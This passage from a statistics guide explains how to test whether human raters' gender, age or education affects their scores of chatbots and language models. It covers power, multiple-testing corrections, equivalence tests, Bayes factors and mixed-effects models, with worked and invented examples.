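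Hoenig and Heisey recommend using power to plan studies and confidence intervals to interpret them. A team can use the power table above to judge whether a check on 50 people is likely to be informative, but after collecting the scores, it should look at the confidence interval. Replication Index's *The Abuse of Hoenig and Heisey* (2016) accepts their argument for a single test but defends combining power estimates from many studies. Combined estimates might help show whether published checks on raters are generally too small, but they would not justify using estimated power to interpret any one check.

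### Twelve tests at once

Three attributes and four scoring dimensions make twelve tests. If all twelve null hypotheses were true and the tests were independent, the chance of no significant result at the 5% level would be 0.95¹², or 54%, leaving a 46% chance of at least one false alarm.

In practice the tests are correlated, because the same people supply all the scores, and someone who enjoyed a conversation may rate both its fluency and its interaction highly. If the four dimensions were perfectly correlated, there would be only three distinct tests, one per attribute, and the chance of at least one false alarm would be 14%. If the attributes are independent, the true chance is between 14% and 46%.

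The best-known remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With twelve tests, a result is significant only if its p-value is below 0.05/12, or about 0.0042. This keeps the chance of one or more false positives at or below 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

The correction is useful when researchers hope for a significant result, because it makes their claim harder to establish. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* notes that researchers do not always adjust their thresholds when they run several tests, which increases the risk of false positives. A team checking its raters usually hopes for a non-significant result, and then the correction makes the hoped-for result easier to get:

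| True difference between men and women | Power at 0.05 | Power at 0.0042 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 standard deviations | 17% | 3% |
| 0.5 standard deviations | 39% | 11% |
| 0.8 standard deviations | 77% | 41% |
| 1.0 standard deviation | 92% | 66% |

Suppose women rate all four dimensions 0.3 standard deviations lower than men. If the tests were independent, all four gender tests would be non-significant in 47% of studies at the usual threshold and in 88% with the correction. A team could make the check even easier to pass by adding irrelevant attributes, since each one lowers the corrected threshold.

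Applying the same correction to the fluency example widens the confidence interval from [−0.21, 0.81] to about [−0.47, 1.07]. The wider interval includes larger differences in both directions, so the corrected result gives less support to the claim that men and women rate alike. A sensible policy is to publish all twelve estimated differences with their intervals, state how many tests the team ran, and treat any uncorrected p-value below 0.05 as a reason to look more closely at the scores.

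Correcting for multiple tests can make a null result look stronger than it is. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) tests emotional intelligence in language models using 200 conversations between people and chatbots. The researchers checked whether each of 11 models scored differently on the 162 shorter conversations and the 38 longer ones. After the Holm–Bonferroni correction, which is slightly less strict than Bonferroni, every p-value for the overall score was 1.0. With 11 tests, however, this correction turns even an original p-value of 0.1 into 1.0.

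Lubrano and colleagues took the result as evidence that conversation length has little to do with model quality. But the estimated differences between short and long conversations were as large as 1.3 points, while only 4.2 points separated the best model from the worst. They support their view better by reporting that the effects were small relative to the variation between conversations, and they acknowledge that 38 long conversations are too few to detect modest effects.

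Several non-significant results can together point towards a difference. Greenland and colleagues give the example of five studies of the same hypothesis, each with p = 0.10. Fisher's method combines independent p-values by adding up their natural logarithms and multiplying the sum by −2. For these five studies, it gives an overall p-value of 0.01.

The same calculation on Yu and colleagues' twelve p-values gives a combined p-value of 0.056. If the null hypotheses were true, the twelve should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, but only one is above 0.4. This is weak evidence that the groups differ, because Fisher's method requires independent tests and these all used the same 50 volunteers. The tests may also have treated repeated scores as independent, which would distort each p-value. Still, the twelve non-significant results do not amount to twelve separate pieces of evidence that the groups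 agree.

Readers also see only the tests a team chose to publish. Greenland and colleagues note that selective reporting usually favours significant results, but that researchers with a stake in the null hypothesis have an incentive to favour non-significant ones. A team that wants to show its raters were unbiased has such a stake, which is another reason to settle the analysis in advance.

### A correlation that fell from 0.78 to 0.40

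Small samples can produce a striking false pattern as easily as they can hide a real one. Lubrano and colleagues encountered this when they asked whether people better understand the preferences of someone of their own gender. In a pilot study, annotators read seven AttuneBench conversations and predicted how the original participants had answered yes-or-no questions about what they wanted from the chatbot. The pilot measured the annotators' accuracy, not how harshly they scored.

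Two annotators and seven conversations gave 14 annotator-participant pairs. The correlation between sharing a gender and predicting accurately was 0.78, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. A standard test would give p ≈ 0.001, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.43 to 0.93. A team with only this result might have concluded that it needed to match annotators to participants by gender.

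Lubrano and colleagues then added a third annotator, a man who predicted mostly women's answers and did so reasonably well. The correlation fell to 0.40, below the 0.43 it had to exceed to be significant with 21 pairs.

Adding one person turned a strong, significant result into a non-significant one. The first p-value was misleading partly because the 14 pairs came from only two annotators. If one of them was better at the task and shared a gender with more of the participants, the correlation would reflect that person's skill.

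The second result does not show that gender is irrelevant either. If the 21 pairs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation of 0.40 would run from about −0.04 to 0.71, and the true uncertainty is greater because there were only three annotators. Part of the remaining correlation may also come from individual skill, since the third annotator's average accuracy was 74%, compared with 81% and 80% for the other two.

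Lubrano and colleagues published both figures to discourage readers from overinterpreting such small samples. They concluded that similarity between annotator and participant did not robustly predict accuracy, and that the pilot could have missed real effects. They also suggested that the result is evidence against the strong claim that annotators must be demographically matched to participants, but an interval that reaches 0.71 gives that suggestion little support.

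Significant results from small studies tend to be exaggerated because a small sample needs a large gap to reach significance. With 31 men, 19 women and a standard deviation of 0.84, a gap must be at least 0.49 points to be significant. If the true gap is 0.25 points, every such study that finds a significant gap in the right direction will report one at least about twice as large as the real one. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* found a pattern consistent with this in published comparisons of systems, where the estimated effects got smaller as the samples got larger.

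### When the routine check is good enough

The usual check is quick and easy because the team already has the scores, needs to ask each rater only a few questions, and can run the tests in minutes. It is also reasonably good at finding large differences. If women rated a chatbot one standard deviation lower than men did, a test on 31 men and 19 women would detect the difference 92% of the time.

Readers who know the group sizes and roughly how much scores vary can use even a bare "p > 0.05" to rule out gaps above a certain size. In this panel, a non-significant result means the observed gap was less than 0.49 points. The confidence interval extends 0.49 points on either side of the observed gap, so it excludes a gap of one point. When the five youngest raters are compared with the three oldest, the same reasoning rules out only gaps of more than about 2.5 points, which would be extraordinary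 on a five-point scale.

The check is therefore worth relying on when only a large difference would change the team's conclusion and each group has at least about 20 people. As earlier sections explain, it still requires one score per rater and comparable outputs for each group. For a claim that one system beats another, it also requires a test on the differences between the two systems' scores.

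Whether a difference would change the conclusion depends partly on the make-up of the panel. Suppose half of a chatbot's intended users are women, but the panel is 62% male. The panel's average is too high by 12% of the gender gap (men's average rating minus women's). For a gap in the interval from −0.21 to 0.81, the error is between −0.03 and 0.10 points. If the team only wants to show that the chatbot's average fluency is above 3.5, and the panel gave it 3.99, no gap in that interval would change the conclusion. If the team wants to show that the average is above 3.95, a modest gap could change it.

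In cases like the first, the team has a sound argument for ignoring the gender difference, based on the interval and the panel's make-up, not on the p-value. A team that wants to claim that the difference itself is negligible has to specify in advance how small a difference counts as negligible, and then run an equivalence test.

### Reporting a null result

Yu and colleagues' phrase "we cannot reject the null hypothesis" is accurate, but few readers will know how little it rules out. Phrases such as "the raters showed no gender bias" or "we confirmed that age had no effect" claim more than the test can support. A good report gives the estimated difference and its interval, and says in ordinary words which differences remain possible. For the invented examples, a team could write:

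- "Men's mean fluency score was 0.30 points higher than women's (31 men, 19 women; 95% CI −0.21 to 0.81; p = 0.24). These data are compatible with no difference, but also with men scoring up to 0.8 points higher or women scoring up to 0.2 points higher."
- "The panel included only five people aged 10–18 and three aged 60–70, so we cannot tell whether the youngest and oldest users would rate the system differently."
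- "We ran 12 tests of gender, age and education, and none was significant at 0.05 before any correction. For gender, the panel had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.7 points and would probably have missed one of 0.3 points."

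## Showing that a difference is too small to matter

A team can show that the gap between men's and women's mean ratings is smaller than a chosen size, but not that it is exactly zero. The team first decides how large a gap would have to be to matter, then runs an equivalence test. A significant result supports the claim that the gap is too small to matter by that standard.

Researchers often report no effect without showing that the difference is too small to matter. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, counted 108 articles in one psychology journal that used the words "no effect", and almost all of them based that claim on a non-significant result. Lakens's example of this mistake, "there were no gender effects, p > .10", could appear in many checks on raters.

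### Setting the smallest difference that matters

The smallest difference that matters depends on the decision that the ratings support. Suppose a team will replace its old chatbot only if the new one leads by at least 0.4 points, and every rater scores both. The team doesn't want the panel's gender mix to change that lead by more than a tenth, or 0.04 points. If the panel is 62% male and half of the users are women, the mix changes the lead by 12% of the difference between the men's average lead and the women's. The smallest difference that matters is then 0.04/0.12, or 0.33 points. If all the users were women, the mix would change the lead by 62% of that difference, and the smallest difference that matters would be 0.06 points.

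The 0.4 in this calculation has to come from outside the study, for example from earlier evaluations or from the cost of switching. If the team used the lead it had just observed, a lead inflated by chance would make it easier to conclude that differences between groups of raters are too small to matter.

In *Response drift across frontier large language models*, Aledhari, Aledhari and colleagues (2026) had 47 people rate how closely the answers of ten AI models matched an expert's. They wanted to show that eight of the models were equivalent, and set the equivalence bound at 5 percentage points, or 0.2 points on their five-point scale. They justified this bound by the much larger gap between these eight models and the best two, which they reported as 30 to 48 percentage points across subject areas. They call the bound pre-specified, but the gap they used to justify it came from the same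 ratings. The gap was also only 19 percentage points in one area, professional knowledge.

Many teams state the bound in standard deviations instead. This is convenient for planning, but it makes the bound's size in rating points depend on how noisy the ratings are. If careless raters doubled the standard deviation from 0.8 to 1.6 points, a bound of 0.3 standard deviations would grow from 0.24 to 0.48 points, even though the decision had not changed.

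Omar, Dror and colleagues (2026) ran into an extreme form of this problem in *AltRA-Test*. Their test checks whether a language model can replace one human annotator in a panel. It allows disagreement within the panel to rise by a tenth, so the allowed increase is larger when the humans disagree more. In their simulations, a model that answered at random could pass once human agreement fell below 0.1, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They therefore recommend the test only where agreement is at least 0.2. A check on raters can avoid this problem by setting the bound in rating points.

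### The two one-sided tests procedure

The usual equivalence test comes from drug regulation. Schuirmann (1987), in *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach*, worked at the US Food and Drug Administration on how to show that two versions of a drug reach the bloodstream to the same extent. The procedure swaps the roles of the two hypotheses:

- Null hypothesis: the gap is at least as large as the bound, in one direction or the other.
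- Alternative hypothesis: the gap lies between the bounds.

The burden of proof therefore falls on the team that claims its groups are alike. In the invented fluency example, men's mean rating was 0.30 points higher than women's, with a standard error of 0.2516. With bounds of half a point, the test goes as follows:

1. Before seeing the scores, set the bounds at −0.5 and 0.5.
2. Test whether the gap is above the lower bound: t = (0.30 + 0.5)/0.2516 = 3.18, with a one-sided p-value of 0.002.
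3. Test whether the gap is below the upper bound: t = (0.30 − 0.5)/0.2516 = −0.80, with a one-sided p-value of 0.22.
4. Conclude that the groups are equivalent only if both p-values are below 0.05, and report the larger one.

The larger p-value is 0.22, so the team has not shown that the gap is under half a point. It has ruled out that women rate half a point higher than men, but not that men rate half a point higher than women.

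A team can get the same answer by checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between the bounds. Here it runs from −0.13 to 0.73, which crosses the upper bound. The interval is 90% rather than 95% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in its own tail. Running two tests does not raise the error rate above 5%, since both have to succeed.

For comparison, Lakens works through a study that passed the equivalence test. An earlier experiment had found that seeing organic food made people judge others more harshly. When other researchers repeated it with 184 people, the two groups differed by 0.03 points on a seven-point scale. The bounds were 0.384 points either way, and the larger of the two p-values was 0.004.

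Schuirmann proposed the procedure to replace the power approach, in which researchers declared two drugs equivalent if the ordinary test was non-significant and had an estimated power of at least 80% to detect a difference as large as the bound. An evaluation team might make the same argument about its raters, but a more precise study can fail this standard where a less precise one passes. Suppose the bounds are ±20 units, the observed difference is 10 and there are 10 degrees of freedom. Under the power approach, the drugs count as equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, because the difference is then significant. Yet the study with the smaller standard error is much better evidence that the true difference is under 20. Under the two one-sided tests, the drugs count as equivalent only if the standard error is 2.

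### Four possible results

A team can run the ordinary t-test and the equivalence test on the same scores, which gives four possible combinations of results. The first three rows of this table are invented results from 140 men and 140 women, and the last row is the fluency example. All four rows use equivalence bounds of half a point.

| Different from zero? | Equivalent? | Gap | 95% interval | 90% interval |
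|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not significant | Yes | 0.05 | −0.15 to 0.25 | −0.12 to 0.22 |
| Significant | Yes | 0.25 | 0.05 to 0.45 | 0.08 to 0.42 |
| Significant | No | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.80 | 0.43 to 0.77 |
| Not significant | No | 0.30 | −0.21 to 0.81 | −0.13 to 0.73 |

The results in the second row are compatible because men give higher ratings than women, but by less than the team decided would matter. Such results become more common as panels grow. The team can still conclude that the difference is too small to matter and report its size.

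In the last row, the panel was too small to show whether the difference was large enough to matter. The usual check would have given "no significant difference" for both this row and the first.

A published result can pass an equivalence test only narrowly. *Direct Preference Density Alignment for Conversational Audio Equalization* (2026) used ratings on a five-point scale to compare a small language model with OpenAI's GPT-4o mini. The equivalence bounds were 0.25 points, and the 90% interval for the difference ran from 0.002 to 0.229. The models therefore count as equivalent, but they would not have with bounds of 0.2. A common rule of thumb, half a standard deviation, would have given bounds of 0.44.

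### How many raters an equivalence test needs

With 31 men and 19 women, the 90% interval extends 1.68 × √(1/31 + 1/19), or 0.49, standard deviations on each side of the observed difference. That is too wide to fit between bounds of −0.3 and 0.3 standard deviations, even if the two sample means are identical, so the panel cannot show equivalence at that level.

Bounds of half a point are wider, at about 0.6 standard deviations, so the panel could show that the difference between men and women falls within them. But even if both groups had exactly the same population mean, only about 29% of such studies would show this.

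For two groups of equal size and a true gap of zero, the number of raters needed for 80% power is roughly:

raters per group = 2 × (1.645 + 1.282)² / bound² = 17.1 / bound²

The bound is in standard deviations. The 1.645 comes from the 5% threshold, and the 1.282 leaves a 10% chance of failing at each bound. Lakens gives exact figures, shown here with their equivalents in points for a standard deviation of 0.84:

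| Bounds (standard deviations) | In points | Raters per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.2 | 0.17 | 429 |
| ±0.3 | 0.25 | 191 |
| ±0.5 | 0.42 | 70 |
| ±0.6 | 0.50 | 49 |
| ±0.8 | 0.67 | 28 |

These sample sizes are a best case because they assume no true difference between groups. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (2026) points out that the required sample grows without limit as the true difference approaches the bound. With bounds of 0.3 standard deviations, a true difference of 0.1 raises the requirement from 191 to about 310 per group, and a true difference of 0.2 raises it to about 1,240.

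To support a claim that system A beats system B, the team should run the equivalence test on each rater's score for A minus their score for B. In the chatbot example, the bound on that difference was 0.33 points. If the differences had a standard deviation of one point, the team would need about 155 men and 155 women. Few evaluations recruit that many people, so most teams cannot show that their raters' gender is irrelevant to a close comparison.

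### Whether the bounds are arbitrary

A team can pass any equivalence test by choosing wide enough bounds. In the fluency example, the test fails with bounds of 0.7 points and passes with bounds of 0.75. The usual safeguard is for the team to state its bounds before it sees the data. Lakens considers this best practice, as it already is in clinical trials, and adds that an abstract claiming equivalence should include the bounds.

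Stating the bounds in advance stops a team from fitting them to its results, but the bounds also need a reason that readers can assess. Otherwise, a team could commit to bounds of a full point and then claim to have shown that its raters agree well enough to compare two systems 0.2 points apart. Schuirmann insists that the reason must be given by experts in the subject, "not by the statistician!"

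Published reasons for choosing a bound vary in quality. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) set a bound of 3 points on a 100-point scale for translation quality because this was about 0.2 standard deviations and small compared with the usual disagreement between annotators. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026) also chose 0.2 standard deviations, partly because 0.1 would have required an impractically large sample. But the sample size a team can manage has no bearing on how large a difference must be to matter.

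When neither theory nor practice suggests a bound, Lakens allows a team to use the smallest effect its sample can reliably test. For 31 men and 19 women, that would be about 0.87 standard deviations, or 0.73 points. Lakens accepts that such wide bounds would mainly show how uninformative the data are.

Publishing results for several bounds lets readers use the one they think is right. Aledhari and colleagues found all 28 pairs of their eight models equivalent at 5 percentage points, and 24 of the 28 at 3. These counts are hard to reconcile with the test they say they used, Welch's test, which treats the two models' scores as independent. With that test, their published confidence intervals would give the difference between ChatGPT and Llama a 90% interval of about −1.0 to 6.6 points, which extends past the 5-point bound. A paired test might explain the counts, since every model answered the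 same questions and the eight models' scores were highly correlated.

A team can also report the smallest bound its data would have met instead of choosing one. Zhang and Yang (2026) do this in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, which tests whether giving an old and a new version of a language model the same facts brings their scores for research proposals closer together. The estimated effect was 0.06 standard deviations, and they report that their test excludes effects of 0.143 or more. They call such figures "exclusion bounds". For the fluency example, the exclusion bound is 0.73 points, the end of the 90% interval further from zero. A report can therefore state "We can exclude a gap of 0.73 points or more" without claiming that 0.73 points is negligible.

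### Equivalence across several groups

For more than two groups, a team can run an equivalence test on every pair and require all of them to pass, as *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* did for exam questions from three sources. Five age bands would need ten tests, which cannot all pass if some bands have too few raters. For example, with five raters aged 10 to 18 and three aged 60 to 70, the 90% interval extends 1.04 points on each side of the observed gap.

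Campbell and Lakens (2019), in *Can we disregard the whole model?*, offer a single test for all the groups. The bound applies to the share of the variation in scores that group membership accounts for in the population. To get the p-value, the team compares its ordinary F-statistic with the values of F it would expect if that share were exactly at the bound. A small F is then evidence of equivalence. The F-distribution for this comparison has an extra parameter:

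non-centrality = N × bound / (1 − bound)

Campbell and Lakens apply the test to an experiment on whether people drink differently when they know that researchers are studying their drinking. The original analysis compared three groups, with 4,580 students in total, and the ordinary test gave p = 0.66. With a bound of 1% of the variation, the equivalence test gave a p-value of about one in a billion, so the data show that any effect was tiny.

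The invented age example had 50 raters in five bands and F = 0.66. With a bound of 10% of the variation, the p-value is 0.065, so the test does not show equivalence. It would show equivalence only with a bound of about 11% or more. Even that result was lucky, because if age made no difference at all, a panel of this size would have 80% power only with a bound of a little over 21%. Reaching the same power with a bound of 5% would take about 250 raters.

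A share of the variation is also hard to judge, and it can be small even when a small group differs greatly from everyone else. People aged 60 to 70 make up 6% of this panel. If they rated the chatbot 1.2 points lower than everyone else, and the other age bands gave the same average rating, age would account for only about 10% of the variation. A team that cares about older users should therefore set a bound in points for the difference between older people and everyone else, and recruit enough older people to test it. Campbell and Lakens's test also assumes that each group makes up the same proportion of the sample as of the population, which is true of few volunteer panels.

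Testing groups separately can reveal a problem that doesn't show up in the overall result. Omar and colleagues applied their test to ratings of chatbot safety, first with all the raters together and then within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race. Four language models passed with all the raters together, but only one passed in every group. The other three failed among Latinx raters, which Omar and colleagues describe as misalignment with that group. But a model fails their test whenever the data don't show that it is good enough, and that can also happen because the estimate is too uncertain.

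The same logic makes a broad claim of equivalence hard to support. To say that gender, education and age make no meaningful difference on any of four scoring dimensions, a team has to pass all twelve tests. If the tests were independent and each had 80% power, the team would pass all twelve only 7% of the time, even if there were no differences at all. Low power makes equivalence harder to show, whereas it makes the usual check easier to pass.

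### Bayes factors

A Bayes factor compares how probable the data are under two hypotheses. If it is 3 in favour of equal means, the observed scores are three times as probable under equal means as under the alternative. Someone who had thought the two hypotheses equally likely should then give equal means a probability of 75%.

The alternative hypothesis has to make a definite prediction, so the analyst has to add a prior to the claim that the means differ. The prior gives the probability of gaps of each size if the means do differ.

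A quick approximation uses the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that rewards a model for fitting the data and penalises it for every quantity it estimates. Lower is better:

BIC = n × ln(residual sum of squares / n) + number of estimated means × ln(n)

In the fluency example, a model with one mean for everybody leaves a residual sum of squares of 34.84, and a model with separate means for men and women leaves 33.78. The better fit lowers the second model's BIC by 50 × ln(34.84/33.78) = 1.54, but the extra mean raises it by ln(50) = 3.91. The single-mean model therefore has the lower BIC, by 2.37. The Bayes factor is approximately e^(2.37/2), or 3.3 to 1 in favour of equal means.

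By a common convention, which Campbell and Lakens cite, a factor of 3 is "moderate evidence". But the approximation has a prior built into it. For these group sizes, it roughly assumes that if men and women differ, the gap is typically about 1.7 points, on a scale whose ends are four points apart. A gap of 0.30 looks like poor evidence for a hypothesis that predicted something so much larger. More realistic priors give a different answer:

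| Assumption about the gap if the means differ | Bayes factor for equal means |
|---|---|
| Exactly 0.25 points, with men higher | 0.5 |
| Normally distributed around zero, standard deviation 0.25 points | 1.0 |
| Normally distributed around zero, standard deviation 0.5 points | 1.2 |
| Normally distributed around zero, standard deviation 1 point | 2.1 |
| BIC approximation | 3.3 |

Every row uses the same scores, but the result ranges from 2 to 1 against equal means to 3.3 to 1 in favour. With a prior that expects gaps of around a quarter of a point, the study provides no evidence either way. A team that reports a Bayes factor should state its prior in rating points and show how the result changes under other priors. The choice of prior can be criticised as arbitrary, just as the choice of an equivalence bound can, and it is often harder to notice because software supplies a default.

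Even with a good prior, this kind of Bayes factor tests whether the gap is zero, not whether it is small. Suppose the average ratings of 10,000 men and 10,000 women differed by 0.05 points. The BIC approximation would give about 50 to 1 against equal means, while an equivalence test with bounds of 0.1 points would easily pass.

The two approaches seldom contradict each other. Campbell and Lakens simulated regression studies of many sizes and used both methods to classify each result as evidence for an effect, evidence against one, or inconclusive. The methods agreed in 49% to 80% of studies on average, depending on the bound and the Bayes factor threshold. They reached opposite conclusions in fewer than 6%, and in most of the other disagreements one method was inconclusive.

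### What each method lets a team say

| Method | Result for the fluency example | What the team can say |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary t-test | p = 0.24 | "We did not detect a gap between men and women." |
| Equivalence test, bounds of 0.5 points | Larger p = 0.22 | "We could not show that the gap is under half a point." |
| Exclusion bound | 0.73 points | "The data exclude a gap of 0.73 points or more." |
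| Bayes factor | 1.2 to 3.3, for priors with a standard deviation of 0.5 points or more | "The data slightly favour equal means over the wide range of gaps we assumed." |

An equivalence test is usually the best choice for a check on raters, because a team rarely needs the gap to be zero and can often work out how large a gap would change its decision. A Bayes factor suits a researcher whose theory predicts no difference. If the panel has already been recruited and is too small for an equivalence test, the exclusion bound is the most informative of the four figures, because readers can compare it directly with one system's lead over another.

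## Testing attributes, raters and systems in one model

Testing gender, age and education separately, as Yu and colleagues did, cannot isolate their effects when these attributes are correlated. A single regression can estimate the effects of all three together, along with those of the system and the individual rater, but it requires more raters and more careful interpretation.

### An education effect that comes from age

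In this invented panel of 50 people, most of the younger raters have no degree and most of the older ones do.

| Age | No degree | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| Under 25 | 20 raters, mean 4.4 | 5 raters, mean 4.4 |
| 25 and over | 5 raters, mean 3.8 | 20 raters, mean 3.8 |
| All ages | 25 raters, mean 4.28 | 25 raters, mean 3.92 |

Within each age group, people with and without degrees give the same mean score. But overall, graduates give scores 0.36 points lower because they are older on average. If the standard deviation is 0.5 in each of the four combinations of age group and education, a t-test comparing graduates with non-graduates gives t = 2.33 and p = 0.02, so the team would report an education effect that does not exist.

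A regression that includes both age and education compares graduates with non-graduates of the same age. It gives a difference of −0.60 points for age and zero for education, with a 95% confidence interval for education from −0.35 to 0.35. The correlation between age and education makes that interval 25% wider. Only ten raters have a combination of age and education that runs against the correlation, and much of the information for separating the two attributes comes from them.

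Correlated attributes can also hide a real effect. If graduates in the same panel give ratings 0.36 points higher than non-graduates of the same age, both education groups average exactly 4.28, and a t-test on education shows no difference. The regression recovers both effects, −0.60 for age and 0.36 for education.

### Effects that appear only in combinations

Adding an age effect to an education effect assumes that education makes the same difference at every age. In *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety*, Homan, Serapio-García and colleagues (2023) show a similar assumption failing for race and gender. They analysed ratings from 252 people who labelled chatbot conversations as safe, unsafe or unsure. Race alone made little clear difference, and gender alone had an effect of uncertain size. When they allowed the gender difference to vary by race, they estimated that East Asian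 women were 53.5% less likely than White men to call a conversation unsafe. South Asian women were more likely than White raters of either gender to give an answer other than "safe". Comparing all women with all men averages these opposite tendencies.

Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026) reanalysed a hate speech dataset in *Who and What?* and found that age and political ideology combined in a similar way. Neither attribute had a clear effect alone. Older annotators gave lower ratings than younger ones among conservatives, but higher ratings among liberals.

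### Why a coefficient is not a cause

A team can assign raters to systems at random, but not to ages or levels of education. Older raters may differ from younger ones in how often they use chatbots, how well they see the screen and why they volunteered. The coefficient for age includes the effects of any of these differences that the model omits.

Even when a model includes every relevant attribute, its coefficients do not all have the same kind of meaning. In *The Table 2 Fallacy*, Westreich and Greenland (2013) named the mistake of interpreting them all the same way after the table where medical papers usually print them. *Associated-Factor Studies in Biomedical Research* explains that one model applies the same adjustments to every variable, although different variables may need different ones.

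In the panel where education had a real effect, the age coefficient was −0.60, meaning that older raters gave ratings 0.60 points lower than younger raters with the same education. The overall gap between the age groups was only 0.38 points, because more of the older raters had degrees and graduates gave higher ratings. Someone who asks how ageing changes ratings might want the overall gap, since people need time to earn a degree. Adjusting the education coefficient for age doesn't raise this problem here, because a degree cannot change anyone's age.

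In *Re-examining Sexism and Misogyny Classification with Annotator Attitudes*, Jiang, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) put gender and attitudes into one model of whether 43 annotators judged online posts to be sexist. Men were more likely than women to label a post sexist (p = 0.032), but the p-value rose to 0.073 after a correction for multiple tests. Three measures of attitudes, including hostility to feminism, remained significant. The gender coefficient compares men and women with similar attitudes, so it excludes any effect gender may have by shaping those attitudes. It therefore cannot show whether replacing some men with women would change the labels.

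A team that only wants to know how a different mix of annotators would rate the outputs has less need to know what causes the differences between groups. It can estimate the mean rating for each combination of age and education, then weight each mean by that combination's share of the intended users.

### Building the model term by term

Suppose that every rater scores answers from systems A and B to the same set of prompts. A mixed-effects model for the scores is:

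score = baseline + system + gender + age + education + system × gender + system × age + system × education + rater + item + noise

The system term is the difference between A and B. The terms for gender, age and education are differences in severity between groups. Terms with a multiplication sign are group-by-system interactions.

The rater term is a random intercept, a number for how much higher or lower each person scores than others with the same attributes. The model assumes that these numbers come from a normal distribution and estimates its spread. If it fitted each person's number without this assumption, it could not estimate the gender term, because those numbers would already account for every difference between men and women. The item term is a random intercept for each prompt, since some prompts are harder to answer well.

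| What the team wants to know | What to read |
|---|---|
| Does A score higher than B? | System coefficient |
| Is one gender harsher, among people of the same age and education? | Gender coefficient |
| Do men and women differ in how much they prefer A? | System × gender coefficient |
| How much does harshness vary between people with the same attributes? | Spread of the rater term |

For a claim that A beats B, the interactions matter most, because severity cancels when everyone rates both systems.

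The meaning of the first two coefficients also depends on how the software codes the categories. Suppose men give A 4.2 and B 3.6 on average, and women give them 4.0 and 3.8. Many programs code one category as 0 and the other as 1. If the program codes B and men as 0, the system coefficient is 0.6, A's lead among men only. The gender coefficient is 0.2, how much higher women rate B than men do. A reader could easily take this as evidence that women are more lenient in general, although both genders average 3.9. With codes of −0.5 and 0.5, the system coefficient becomes 0.4, A's average lead across the two genders, and the gender coefficient becomes zero. The interaction is −0.4 with either coding.

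### Why the rater term matters

Demographic effects can appear significant when a model has no rater term. Pei and Jurgens had 262 participants each rate the offensiveness of about 50 comments. Their regression included gender, race, age and education, with a random intercept for each comment but none for each rater. Maurer and colleagues repeated this analysis and found that 14 of the 16 demographic coefficients were significant, but none was significant after they added a random intercept for each rater.

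The estimates barely changed. Black participants rated comments 0.18 points more offensive than Asian participants in the first model and 0.19 points in the second. But the standard error grew from 0.045 to 0.160, and the p-value rose from 0.00004 to 0.24. With 50 ratings per person, that increase in the standard error implies a correlation of only about 0.24 between one person's ratings, after allowing for differences between comments. This was enough to make the original standard errors far too small.

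The reanalysis does not rule out an effect of demographics on offensiveness ratings. People aged 25 to 29 rated comments about 0.30 points lower than people over 65, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.61 to 0.02, so the true difference could be large. The finding that people with graduate degrees answered reading questions more accurately also calls for caution, because that model had no rater term either.

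Testing interactions requires a *random slope* as well as a random intercept. The random slope lets the difference between A's and B's scores vary from rater to rater, because people of the same gender, age and education still differ in how much they prefer A to B. Suppose 50 people each score 20 answers from each system, their individual preferences have a standard deviation of 0.5 points, and the noise in single scores has a standard deviation of 0.8. If there were no gender difference in preference, a model without the random slope would still produce a significant one in about 35% of studies.

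In the statistical language R, the full model is:

`score ~ system * (gender + age + education) + (1 + system | rater) + (1 | item)`

The asterisk adds each attribute and its interaction with system. If everyone rated both systems the same number of times, an ordinary regression of each person's average A − B difference on gender, age and education is simpler and gives nearly the same answer.

Published analyses often include only some of these terms. In *PRISM-X* (2026), which tests personalised language models, each participant gave 16 ratings from 0 to 100, covering four models in four domains. The main rating analysis has terms for model and domain and a random intercept for each participant. The intercept accounts for harsh and lenient raters, but without interactions between demographic attributes and model, the analysis cannot show whether different groups preferred different models.

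Even a model with a complete set of terms can leave artefacts of which annotators rated which items. In the hate speech data, Maurer and colleagues found that Hindu annotators seemed to react differently to posts with many misspellings, slang words or non-Latin characters. More Hindu annotators had happened to receive such posts, and they tended to rate them as not hateful. The result, which the researchers attribute to sampling, appeared even though their model had random intercepts for both annotators and posts.

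### The version for five-point scales

A *cumulative link mixed model* is an ordinal regression with the same terms. Four thresholds divide a continuous scale of opinion into the five ratings. For each score k from 1 to 4:

log odds of a rating of k or lower = threshold k − (system + gender + age + education + interactions + rater + item)

The odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it does not. Suppose the thresholds are −3, −1.5, 0 and 1.5. When the terms in brackets add up to zero, 18% of ratings are 5s and the average is 3.45. If the coefficient for women is 0.5, women's odds of rating above any given threshold are e^0.5 (about 1.65) times men's. If the other terms still add up to zero, 27% of women's ratings are 5s and their average is 3.74.

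A coefficient of 0.5 therefore means a difference of about 0.3 points here, but the difference would be much smaller if nearly everyone already gave a 5. A team should convert its coefficients into predicted ratings before judging whether the differences matter. The standard version of the model also assumes that opinions are equally spread out within each group. If one group has more extreme opinions in both directions, the model needs an extra term for the spread.

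Whether the model is linear or ordinal often matters less than which terms it includes. Maurer and colleagues fitted both versions to the offensiveness ratings, and the two sets of standardised estimates correlated at about 0.91.

### How many raters an interaction needs

A panel that can easily detect A's lead over B may have little chance of detecting a difference in that lead between groups. The statistician Andrew Gelman calculates how much larger the sample must be in *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

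For raters who score both systems, the argument starts with each person's A − B difference. If these differences have standard deviation s, A's average lead over B among N raters has a standard error of s/√N. The difference in average lead between two groups of N/2 raters has a standard error of √(s²/(N/2) + s²/(N/2)), or 2s/√N, which is twice as large. If this difference is also half the size of the overall average lead, its ratio to its standard error is a quarter of the overall lead's ratio. Matching that ratio takes 4², or 16, times as many raters.

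A study with 80% power to detect the lead has only 10% power to detect that interaction. The few studies that do detect it overestimate its size by a factor of more than three on average.

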